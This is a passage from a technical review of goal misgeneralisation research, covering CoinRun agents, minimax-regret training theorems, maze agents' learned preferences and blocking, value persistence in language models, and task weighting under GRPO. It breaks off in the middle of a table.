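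Another result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Koch and colleagues' agents had two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic is the obvious place to look for an internal measure of value. In 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent acting on it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, and the critic's estimate did not guide the agent's behaviour, though there could still be some other scale inside the actor.

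### Distinguishing levels and the first theorem

The CoinRun results raise the question of how common the unusual levels need to be. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically and then in experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

They divide the levels of a game by whether pursuing the proxy goal leads to bad behaviour. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the coin is at the end. Training on such a level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy goal well. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true score by more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment. The change from α to β is a mixture shift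 if α is above zero and the levels themselves stay the same, and a coverage gap if α is zero.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximise the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so they assume that it may end with any policy whose average is within a tolerance ε of the best. Scores run from 0 to 1, and V(π, mix) is the average score of policy π on a mix of levels. Theorem 1 is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both of these:

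V(π, training) ≥ best V(training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < best V(deployment) − βC

When distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy can pursue the proxy on every level and still count as nearly optimal there, but lose more than β times C in deployment.

Suppose the best possible score is 1 on every level, the tolerance is 0.02 and C is 0.8. A policy that pursues the proxy scores 1 on non-distinguishing levels and 0.1 on distinguishing ones, so it loses 0.9 on each distinguishing level. These levels make up 90% of deployment, so the theorem guarantees a loss of more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in deployment.

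| Share of distinguishing levels | Average score | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (training) | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| 5% (a different training mix) | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 90% (deployment) | 0.190 | 0.810 |

If 1% of levels are distinguishing, the policy is well within the tolerance of 0.02 and training may end there, but at 5% it falls outside and training has to find a better policy. This policy reaches the tolerance at a share of 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%. The theorem uses the slightly stricter condition α ≤ ε because a policy can lose at most 1 on any level, so at or below that share even a policy that fails completely on distinguishing levels can stay within the tolerance.

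The arithmetic is the same as for policies X and Y, but the threshold now depends on how thorough training is. A longer or better training run has a smaller ε, so a smaller share of distinguishing levels is enough to rule the proxy out.

### Why minimax regret gives protection

Regret is the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best score anyone could get there:

regret(π, level) = best possible score on the level − π's score on the level

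Minimax regret training sets the agent against an adversary, a program that chooses the levels. For any policy, the adversary looks for the mix of levels with the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy whose worst mix is least bad. Theorem 2 is that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective satisfies

V(π, deployment) ≥ best V(deployment) − ε

for every deployment mix made from the game's possible levels. The proof takes three steps:

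1. An agent that can see which level it is in could, in principle, play each one perfectly. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that optimum has an average regret of at most ε on the worst mix the adversary can find.
3. The deployment mix can't be worse than the worst mix, so the policy's regret in deployment is also at most ε.

This argument does not depend on the share α. In the example above, the proxy policy has a regret of 0.9 on distinguishing levels, so the adversary would choose only those levels, and the policy's regret would be far above the tolerance of 0.02. Group distributionally robust optimisation relies on a similar idea, but someone has to label the groups. Here, nobody has to know what the proxy is, because the adversary chooses levels by regret alone.

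An adversary that selects levels for low scores instead of high regret doesn't work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze where the agent has to find cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary collected were impossible because walls cut off the cheese, compared with around 18% of ordinary levels. An agent can't learn anything from a level where every policy scores zero. Such a level also has zero regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly wouldn't favor it.

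The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell which level it is in. Two levels might look identical but call for opposite actions, so every policy has some regret on at least one of them. Once training has reduced the agent's regret to that unavoidable amount, it no longer pushes the agent to improve on easier mixes. The shortfall in deployment can be as large as ε plus the amount by which the unavoidable regret on the adversary's mix exceeds that on the deployment mix.

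### Thresholds in three small games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. For ordinary training, they used domain randomisation, which draws each new batch of levels at random from a fixed mix.

| Game | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
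|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the common training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Below the thresholds, agents learned to play well for the wrong goal. They scored well on common levels but badly on distinguishing ones, where, depending on the game, they went to the corner, took the dish or carried around more keys than they could use.

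Even these small shares add up to many mazes. The published training settings imply that a run on either cheese game used roughly 1.6 million mazes. An agent in Cheese in the Corner could therefore see over 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, 1% of the total, and still learn to go to the corner. Ordinary training used new mazes throughout, so the agent couldn't have memorised the exceptions as the Waterbirds network memorised its 56 rare images.

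The 2% in CoinRun falls between these thresholds, but it was only the lowest share above zero that Koch and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might also have helped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, which slightly overstates the result, because failures kept falling at higher shares.

The threshold varies even within one game, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold for all games. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marked the position of the cheese once and that of the dish six times, to make the dish more prominent. When the researchers marked the dish only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at very small values of α. Extra copies made it much more likely to fail. Longer training helped a little, which is consistent with Theorem 1. With α at 0.1%, agents gradually stopped going for the dish when training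 continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower values, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

### How far regret-based training lowered the thresholds

Real adversaries only approximate the ideal one in Theorem 2, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. The first, prioritised level replay, stores the 4,096 levels it has found with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between sampling new levels, to estimate the agent's regret on them, and training the agent on stored levels. The second, ACCEL, does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the altered copies if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes never turned a common level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL could make many variations of a distinguishing level it already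 had.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed, and some worked with fewer. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which worked in all three games at every share down to 0.001%. At that share, random sampling would have produced only a few dozen distinguishing levels in a whole run, but ACCEL filled its store with copies of them.

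These methods failed when there were no distinguishing levels to copy. Even then, ACCEL succeeded once the researchers allowed changes that could create such levels, such as moving the cheese. An adversary can therefore add situations missing from training if its designers give it a way to build them.

The weak point is that measuring regret requires knowing the best possible score. In Keys and Chests, the researchers calculated that score exactly by checking all 21,600 relevant orders in which an agent could collect keys and open chests. This isn't possible for most tasks, so they also tested estimating regret as the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training.

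In a hypothetical level with three chests, the agent keeps getting distracted by keys and has never opened more than one chest, so its true regret is two chests. Its best recorded score and its current average are both one chest, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary discards the level the agent most needs. A level with many chests, where the agent's luck varies, shows a gap between its best and average scores and stays in the store. Chests were so scarce in the distinguishing levels that the agent was unlikely to score highly by chance. ACCEL seems to have made the problem worse by multiplying the wrong levels.

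Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, note that regret estimates based on the best past score need at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Their alternative compares the outcome of an attempt with the agent's highest estimate of future reward at any point during it. In mazes where a few levels required finding a key first, this improved results for every adversary they tried it with. But the agent's estimate can be too optimistic about impossible levels, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. That rule could also exclude a solvable level that an agent never solves because it is pursuing a proxy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge, and describes the opposite error, in which an adversary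 concentrates on levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

### A similar threshold in language models

Language models can also fail to learn something that makes up too small a share of their training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, was still near zero at 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

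More training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, since storing biographies leaves less capacity for predicting web text. If a biography appears below a certain frequency, the model lowers its average error more by using that capacity for web text.

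The result therefore depends on how often each fact appears, and the biographies' share of the whole dataset can be misleading. With the full set of biographies, the larger model's accuracy stayed near zero at every share up to 30%. It rose to about 40% when the researchers discarded almost half of the biographies, so that the remaining ones appeared more often. The necessary frequency also falls as models grow. In one set of experiments, it fell by slightly more than half when a model's size doubled.

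As in the maze results, rare material affects the average so little that training can end without the model having learned it, but the causes differ. An agent that always goes to the cheese loses nothing in mazes where the cheese is in the corner, so the intended goal doesn't compete with good play elsewhere, whereas a stored biography does compete with web text. Biographies are also separate facts, while every maze with the cheese somewhere new teaches the same lesson. The closest equivalent in Gu and colleagues' experiments is a single skill, calculating the slope between two points, which showed a similarly sharp threshold. Their experiments are good evidence that thresholds in the training mix occur in language models. They don't show whether a language model's goals change at a threshold, because the models learned only to predict text and had no proxy goal to pursue.

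### When the rare levels have no reliable reward

Theorem 1 shows only that a bad policy can pass as nearly optimal. Many other policies pass too, including ones that pursue the intended goal, and the theorem doesn't predict which one training will find. That depends on things like how prominently the input marks the dish. The 1% and 10% thresholds don't directly test the theorem, because nobody measured the tolerance ε in those runs. Brown and Young study which behaviour is likely by asking whether training history predicts it in agents trained on one goal after another.

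Theorem 2 has a different limitation. It holds for policies close to the minimax optimum, which current methods don't always find. At certain positions in the maze, even some of the better agents failed to go to the cheese. The mazes are also tiny, and a short program can generate every situation an agent will meet, but nobody has such a program for the requests people send to a chatbot.

The most demanding assumption behind regret-based training is that the reward is correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that reward functions may be wrong in just those cases. If so, the training could do harm. The adversary looks for levels where the agent falls short under the given reward, so a mistaken reward in an unusual situation would lead to extra training towards the mistake. The reward is much less certain when a person or another model judges an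 unusual conversation than when a program checks whether a mouse in a maze has reached the cheese.

Sometimes developers have no training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, or no reward for those levels. They can instead let the agent ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests this in CoinRun, weighing how often the agent gets the coin against how often it asks an expert, whose time is expensive.

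Armstrong and colleagues tried to use much less human input. Their agent looked at images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and a proprietary algorithm identified reaching the end and getting the coin as two possible goals that would each explain its earlier rewards. A person could then choose between the goals by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without the person's choice, collected it in 65.42%.

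## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

The agents that hoarded keys and shields could have been following a learned scale of values or a fixed routine, and neither experiment varied which goals earned reward in training. Brown and Young trained maze agents on different goals, sometimes one after another, and then made each agent choose between objects it had never encountered together. This is the most direct test described so far of whether agents carry learned values into new situations and combine them.

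### The mazes and the objects

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid where every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent receives an image of the grid and moves one cell at a time towards a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Training used three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), for 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on only one goal, while others trained on one and then a second, so an agent could learn to reach blue diamonds and later red crosses without ever seeing both in one maze. In some runs, the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

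The main analysis covers 108 agents. For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the number of objects to 24. Every agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects. An episode could end without the agent reaching either object.

### One score per object

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. Every object gets one number, V, and the difference between two numbers gives the probability that the agent picks one object over the other:

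P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

When two objects have equal scores, the agent picks each half the time. A lead of 200 points raises an object's chance to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Reaching neither object also counts as an option, with a score fixed at zero, so the agent tends to ignore objects with negative scores. Most objects had negative scores, though agents that had trained on more colours and shapes pursued more objects.

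These scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The check held out a quarter of the pairs at a time and covered a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distractors. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

A score for each of the 24 objects summarised the results of 276 contests fairly well. Training didn't guarantee this, because an agent that has only ever seen one object per maze has no reason to rank objects. It could have headed for whichever object was nearest, which would have made every pair a near-tie, or its choices could have been circular.

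The scores were also close to sums of a value for colour and a value for shape. Brown and Young tried fitting each agent's choices with just ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, so that the value of a red cross was the value of red plus the value of a cross. On their measure of error, where zero is a perfect fit, separate scores for every object reached 0.092, the sums reached 0.125, and treating all outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368. These errors were measured on the same choices used for the fit, so they don't test predictions of new choices. Still, internal reward aggregation would lead one to expect this kind of addition when an agent meets a new combination of things it has learned to pursue.

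### Some features count more than others

An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds, and its preference for diamonds was only weak. Every goal each agent had met had both the colour and the shape, so neither agent had more reason to value one than the other. Across all the agents trained on a single goal without distractors, shape tended to affect preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

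The agents in Koch and colleagues' maze chose by colour, so neither preference holds in general. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that result using more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many went to the line, while others still went to the gem.

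The agents' apparent preference for shape was probably also based on colour. Screens make yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that happens to use the green channel will also respond to a green line. In a version with black backgrounds, agents' choices between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line.

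This matters for Brown and Young's results because they trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That is reasonable for averages but not for rare cases. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. One run per training history would almost certainly miss an agent like that.

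### Early values persist and block later ones

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents without distractors by comparing each with agents whose first goal had a different colour or shape. Features that appeared only in the first stage scored much higher than they would have otherwise.

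This is less surprising than it sounds because no blue diamond appears in the second stage, so an agent loses nothing by keeping its old goal of reaching one. In the previous section's terms, the second-stage levels are non-distinguishing for that goal.

A value that an agent already has can also stop a new one from forming. Agents trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses much less than agents trained on red crosses from the start. Their preference for red grew instead. Going to red things already led them to the new goal, so also valuing the shape would have helped little. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some agents it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

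Psychologists have long known a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. If a tone then appears together with the light before the food, the animal learns little about the tone. On the standard account, the Rescorla–Wagner model, learning depends on the difference between what the animal expects and what happens. The animal already expects food when it sees the light, so there is little difference left for it to learn from when the tone is added.

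Because of blocking, the order of training can matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less when it was part of the second goal rather than the first. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing their order had no strong effect.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables and simulates how training would change those. It works as follows:

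1. Start all ten hidden variables at the same value.
2. Turn them into a value for each colour and shape, using a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. The matrix sets how fast the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another.
3. Add an object's colour value and shape value to get its total value, v.
4. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of choosing a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
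5. Simulate the first training stage by adjusting the hidden variables, in 100 small steps, to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A bonus for randomness stops the values from growing without limit.
6. Begin the next stage from wherever the last one ended.

The saliency matrix, the size of the bonus and the starting value contain 57 numbers in total, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young chose these numbers by comparing the simulated choices with real ones. After that, the method's only input is the list of goals and distractors in each stage.

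In the mathematical description without distractors, each stage raises the goal's total value to a fixed target, and the goal's features share the increase. In a simplified hypothetical case, the target is 12, all values start at zero, training on one feature doesn't affect any other, and the agent learns to value crosses twice as fast as it learns to value diamonds or the colour red.

Training on red diamonds then gives red and diamond 6 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage worth 6, because it is red. The second stage has to add only 6 more, with 2 going to red and 4 to cross.

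| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 8 | 4 | 8 |

In the second row, diamonds have kept their value, and crosses have half the value they would have had without the first stage. Given a choice between a green diamond and a green cross, the agent in the second row would favour the diamond and the agent in the third row would favour the cross, though both trained on the same two goals. If the goals had shared no feature, the order of training would have made no difference in this simplified case.

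### How accurate the predictions were

The hardest test was predicting the effects of a kind of training that the method had not been fitted to. Brown and Young fitted the 57 numbers on agents with one training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two. They also fitted the numbers on agents without distractors and predicted the choices of agents with distractors. The table gives the prediction error, on the same scale as before, for the full method and two cut-down versions.

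| Method | Held-out training histories | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

When fitted only to one-stage agents, the full method had roughly half the error of the uniform guess on two-stage agents. When Brown and Young fitted it to all the data, it correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs. Its accuracy was 79.03% when they ignored how often agents reached neither object and considered only the relative preference between the two. The version that used only the last stage scored 77.28% and 71.69% on these measures, so including the earlier goal helped considerably.

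Knowing which goal came first helped much less. The order-blind version, which simulates training on both goals at once, did nearly as well as the full method. Training order does affect the agents, but it accounts for a small part of the differences between them. Brown and Young suggest that their method may not fully capture order effects.

These results count against the idea that nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do outside training. An agent that goes to a blue diamond in a maze meant for red crosses is an example of goal misgeneralisation, but someone who knew its training history could have expected it. The results also put a rough limit on how much chance matters. If a different random seed often reversed an agent's preferences, predictions from training history alone couldn't have been this accurate for agents that were new to the method.

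The accuracy depended on having many similar agents to learn from. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that watching an agent in one environment is often not enough to determine what it would choose in another, even if it is competent and always does what it believes is best. In their example, an AI system chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the system has done so far, but they would lead it to choose opposite treatments for the new patients.

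Brown and Young avoided this limit by fitting their method to choices other agents had made outside training. Fitting it to one model's training record wouldn't be enough, so a developer would need something similar, such as a family of smaller models with varied training histories, tested in the kinds of situation that matter.

### Persistence in language models

Language models go through several training stages too, and their early values can also last. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the positions models took on subjects such as immigration and abortion as training went on. Supervised training on example answers set these positions, often very early. The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, rarely changed them much.

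The reason seems to be that the better and worse answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values, so training on them put little pressure on models to change. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with clearly different values, the later stage did shift the models' positions. Similarly, nothing in the second stage of the maze training reduced an agent's reward for acting on an old preference.

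Some preferences survive even when the new data oppose them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They made eleven versions of one language model, with leanings from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and trained each further on various mixes of the two parties' answers. A second round of supervised training on a roughly even mix removed every version's leaning.

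Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one given answer over another, barely changed the models' leanings when the mix was even. Versions with an extreme leaning became balanced only when a clear majority of the new examples came from the other party. In training sequences that included GRPO, some versions stayed unbalanced whatever the mix. This may be because GRPO learns from differences in reward among the model's own answers, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer has little to learn from.

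How long an early value lasts therefore depends on the training method as well as the data. Brown and Young tried only one reinforcement learning algorithm, on one small type of network. They also trained their agents on the goals in sequence, never on both at once. The success of the order-blind version suggests that training on both together might produce similar preferences, but nobody has tested this with maze agents.

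Liu and colleagues did train on true mixtures, and found that models exaggerated them. When one group supplied more than half of the examples, models that answered directly sided with it more often than its share of the examples, on questions covered in training. The exaggeration was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Models that simply weighted the groups by their training proportions wouldn't show this difference.

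### What the scores leave open

The maze results fit internal reward aggregation better than a set of unrelated habits, because the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects followed a common scale. That scale came partly from how the network learned from images, which led agents to value crosses more than diamonds. The training histories varied which objects were goals but not how much reward each one earned, so the experiments can't show whether changing the reward weights would change the agents' trade-offs to match.

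Scores fitted to choices also can't show what happens inside a network. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to an agent's goals, since an agent may fail for lack of skill or behave well for the wrong reasons. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate text versions of grid mazes. In mazes with a key but no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Either a learned value for keys or a habit of fetching them would explain this. The researchers also recovered a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions from the network's internal activity, but this doesn't settle why the model went for the key.

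A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, went further and changed the internal activity of an agent's network. The agent had learned a game in which it had to collect a blue key, then a green key, then a red key, and finally a gem. In a test maze with no locks, where any order would work, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same constant to every activation in one layer of the network made it go for the green key first in up to 94% of runs, and it could still find its way around.

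In this network, the same internal channels responded to all the targets, and their overall level of activity showed which target came next. This level had a measurable effect on the agent's choices, but it seems to track progress through a fixed sequence rather than how much each object is worth. Brown and Young haven't reported a comparable search inside their agents for a quantity that follows the scores.

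## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on several tasks at once

Brown and Young trained their maze agents on one goal and then another, but developers of language models often train on many tasks together, in proportions they set beforehand. A task's influence on the model can be very different from its share of the prompts, because many of its prompts may not change the model at all and the rest may change it by unusually large or small amounts.

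### Gradients and advantages

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which the average reward would rise if that parameter increased slightly. At every training step, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the gradient. The gradient's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a longer gradient generally changes the model more.

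When a batch of prompts contains M tasks in equal numbers, the overall gradient is the average of the tasks' gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

A task with a much longer gradient than the others dominates this average. Whether that harms the other tasks depends on the direction of their gradients. A small step along the gradient of task 1 changes the reward on task 2 by approximately:

change in reward on task 2 ≈ step size × (g₁ · g₂)

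The dot product g₁ · g₂ is the sum of the products of the gradients' matching entries. If it is positive, training on task 1 also improves task 2. If it is negative, the tasks interfere with each other. If it is zero, the gradients are at right angles, and a small step for one task barely changes the reward on the other.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the gradient from the model's own responses:

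gradient ≈ average over responses of [advantage × gradient of the response's log-probability]

The advantage is how much better a response scored than the model's usual response to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### How GRPO works

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, estimates advantages by comparing several responses to one prompt:

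1. The model writes a group of G responses to the prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader gives each response a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.
5. It limits the size of the change. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and once a token's probability has moved by more than about 20% in the intended direction, moving it further earns nothing. Some versions also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model.

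Suppose a model writes four responses and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the reward for a correct response were 10 instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger, but the advantages would stay the same.

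Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a developer can't make a task count for more by multiplying all its rewards by the same number. That would work if training simply averaged the rewards.

If each prompt belongs to a single task, GRPO compares responses only within that task, so it doesn't directly train the model to put rewards from mathematics and programming on a common internal scale. A model might still develop such a scale for other reasons, and the training pressure is different when graders combine several reward signals for one answer.

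### Prompts that produce no gradient

If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward gradient. This happens when the responses are all right or all wrong.

With right-or-wrong rewards and a probability p of getting each response right, the chance that a group of G responses produces no gradient is:

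pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time. It is 66% when the model succeeds either 95% or 5% of the time, and 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time. Tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model therefore lose much of their effective weight.

In an invented example, a developer samples 100 prompts from task A and 100 from task B. 80% of the prompts from A produce no gradient, compared with 20% from B, so the mixture of prompts that change the model is 20:80 rather than 50:50. To get equal numbers of prompts that produce a gradient, the developer would have to sample A four times as often as B.

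Differences like this occur in practice. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents that carry out long tasks using software tools. They first screened most of their training tasks with eight attempts each. All eight attempts failed on 83% of the tasks that involved building a software feature, 66% of the code repairs in the first training stage, and 43% of that stage's tasks in a computer terminal. Different models did some of the screening, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

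If developers skip the prompts that a model always fails, the model will never learn to solve them. Zhang and colleagues compared uniform sampling of the feature-building tasks with a selective method that reserved only a quarter of its samples for unsolved ones. After 25 training steps, the model had solved 33 of these tasks for the first time under uniform sampling and 15 under the selective method. The selective method scored about 3 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 8.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

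### Equal sampling, unequal gradients

Tasks that do produce a gradient can also differ in how strongly they change the model. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models with GRPO on two sets of tasks and sampled every task in a set with equal probability.

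The first set contained programming problems, mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, questions about financial tables, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Programming had the largest gradients throughout training, with a squared norm up to 15 times that of MATH. The second set contained only mathematics, and basic arithmetic had squared gradient norms up to 33 times those of two harder datasets.

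Squaring these differences overstates their effect on each update. The square root of 33 is about 5.7, so the model was at times training on arithmetic as if the learning rate were 5.7 times higher than for the harder problems. Developers usually set one learning rate for all tasks. If they lower it to keep training stable on the task with the largest gradients, the model learns the other tasks more slowly.

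The tasks with the largest gradients were not always the ones where the model was learning most. Wu and colleagues measured learning by comparing the average training reward shortly after a given step with the average shortly before it. Programming had the largest gradients in its set but one of the smallest gains. In the second half of training, arithmetic still had the largest gradients of the mathematics tasks but gained the least.

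They then tried sampling tasks according to the size of their gradients, with a minimum of 10% for each task. If gradient size were a good guide to learning, this should have raised average accuracy. It lowered the average in five of six comparisons:

| Model | Four varied tasks: equal sampling | Four varied tasks: by gradient size | Three mathematics tasks: equal sampling | Three mathematics tasks: by gradient size |
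|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Several of these differences are small. The results show that gradient size is a poor guide to where training is useful, but not that it is always misleading.

The cause of the imbalance is unknown. Within a task, larger advantages came with larger gradients, but MATH had much smaller gradients than the financial questions at the same average advantage. Neither difficulty nor length explained the pattern. The financial questions had long prompts and large gradients, but the arithmetic questions had the shortest prompts of all and the largest gradients in their set. Wu and colleagues left correcting the imbalance to future work, so their experiments don't show how much it reduces accuracy.

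The direction of a task's gradient may be more useful than its size for choosing which tasks to train on. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a sampling method that favours subjects that the model can currently learn from and whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of the rest of the training set.

### How Multi-Task GRPO adjusts the weights

*Multi-Task GRPO* tries to control how many useful prompts each task contributes. It gives every task a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats these steps:

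1. Fill a batch with useful prompts in proportion to the weights.
2. Carry out an ordinary GRPO update.
3. For each task k, measure the average reward Jₖ and the improvement Iₖ, which is the change in the task's GRPO objective after the update.
4. Give each task the score sₖ = Iₖ + λJₖ, where λ is a number the developer chooses.
5. Raise the weights of tasks that score below the weighted average and lower the weights of the others.

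Group distributionally robust optimisation, the method from the Waterbirds experiments, sets each group's weight according to its loss. Loss can't be used this way with GRPO, because the GRPO objective can be zero both when the model fails every prompt in a task and when it solves every one. The algorithm must therefore use the rewards to identify the tasks on which the model does badly.

Setting task weights from rewards alone can also concentrate training on one task at a time. When the researchers put all the emphasis on the worst task, its weight quickly rose to nearly one and stayed there until another task became the worst, when the weight jumped to that task. The model got almost no practice on Countdown after the early steps. The objective causes this oscillation, because the weighted average reward is lowest when all the weight is on the task with the lowest reward. The algorithm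 also computes the weights with an exponential function, which speeds up the collapse onto one task.

The improvement signal steadies the weights by separating tasks that are doing badly but learning from tasks that are stuck. In an invented example with λ = 0.2 and equal starting weights, the average score is 0.10:

| Task | Average reward | Improvement | Score | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
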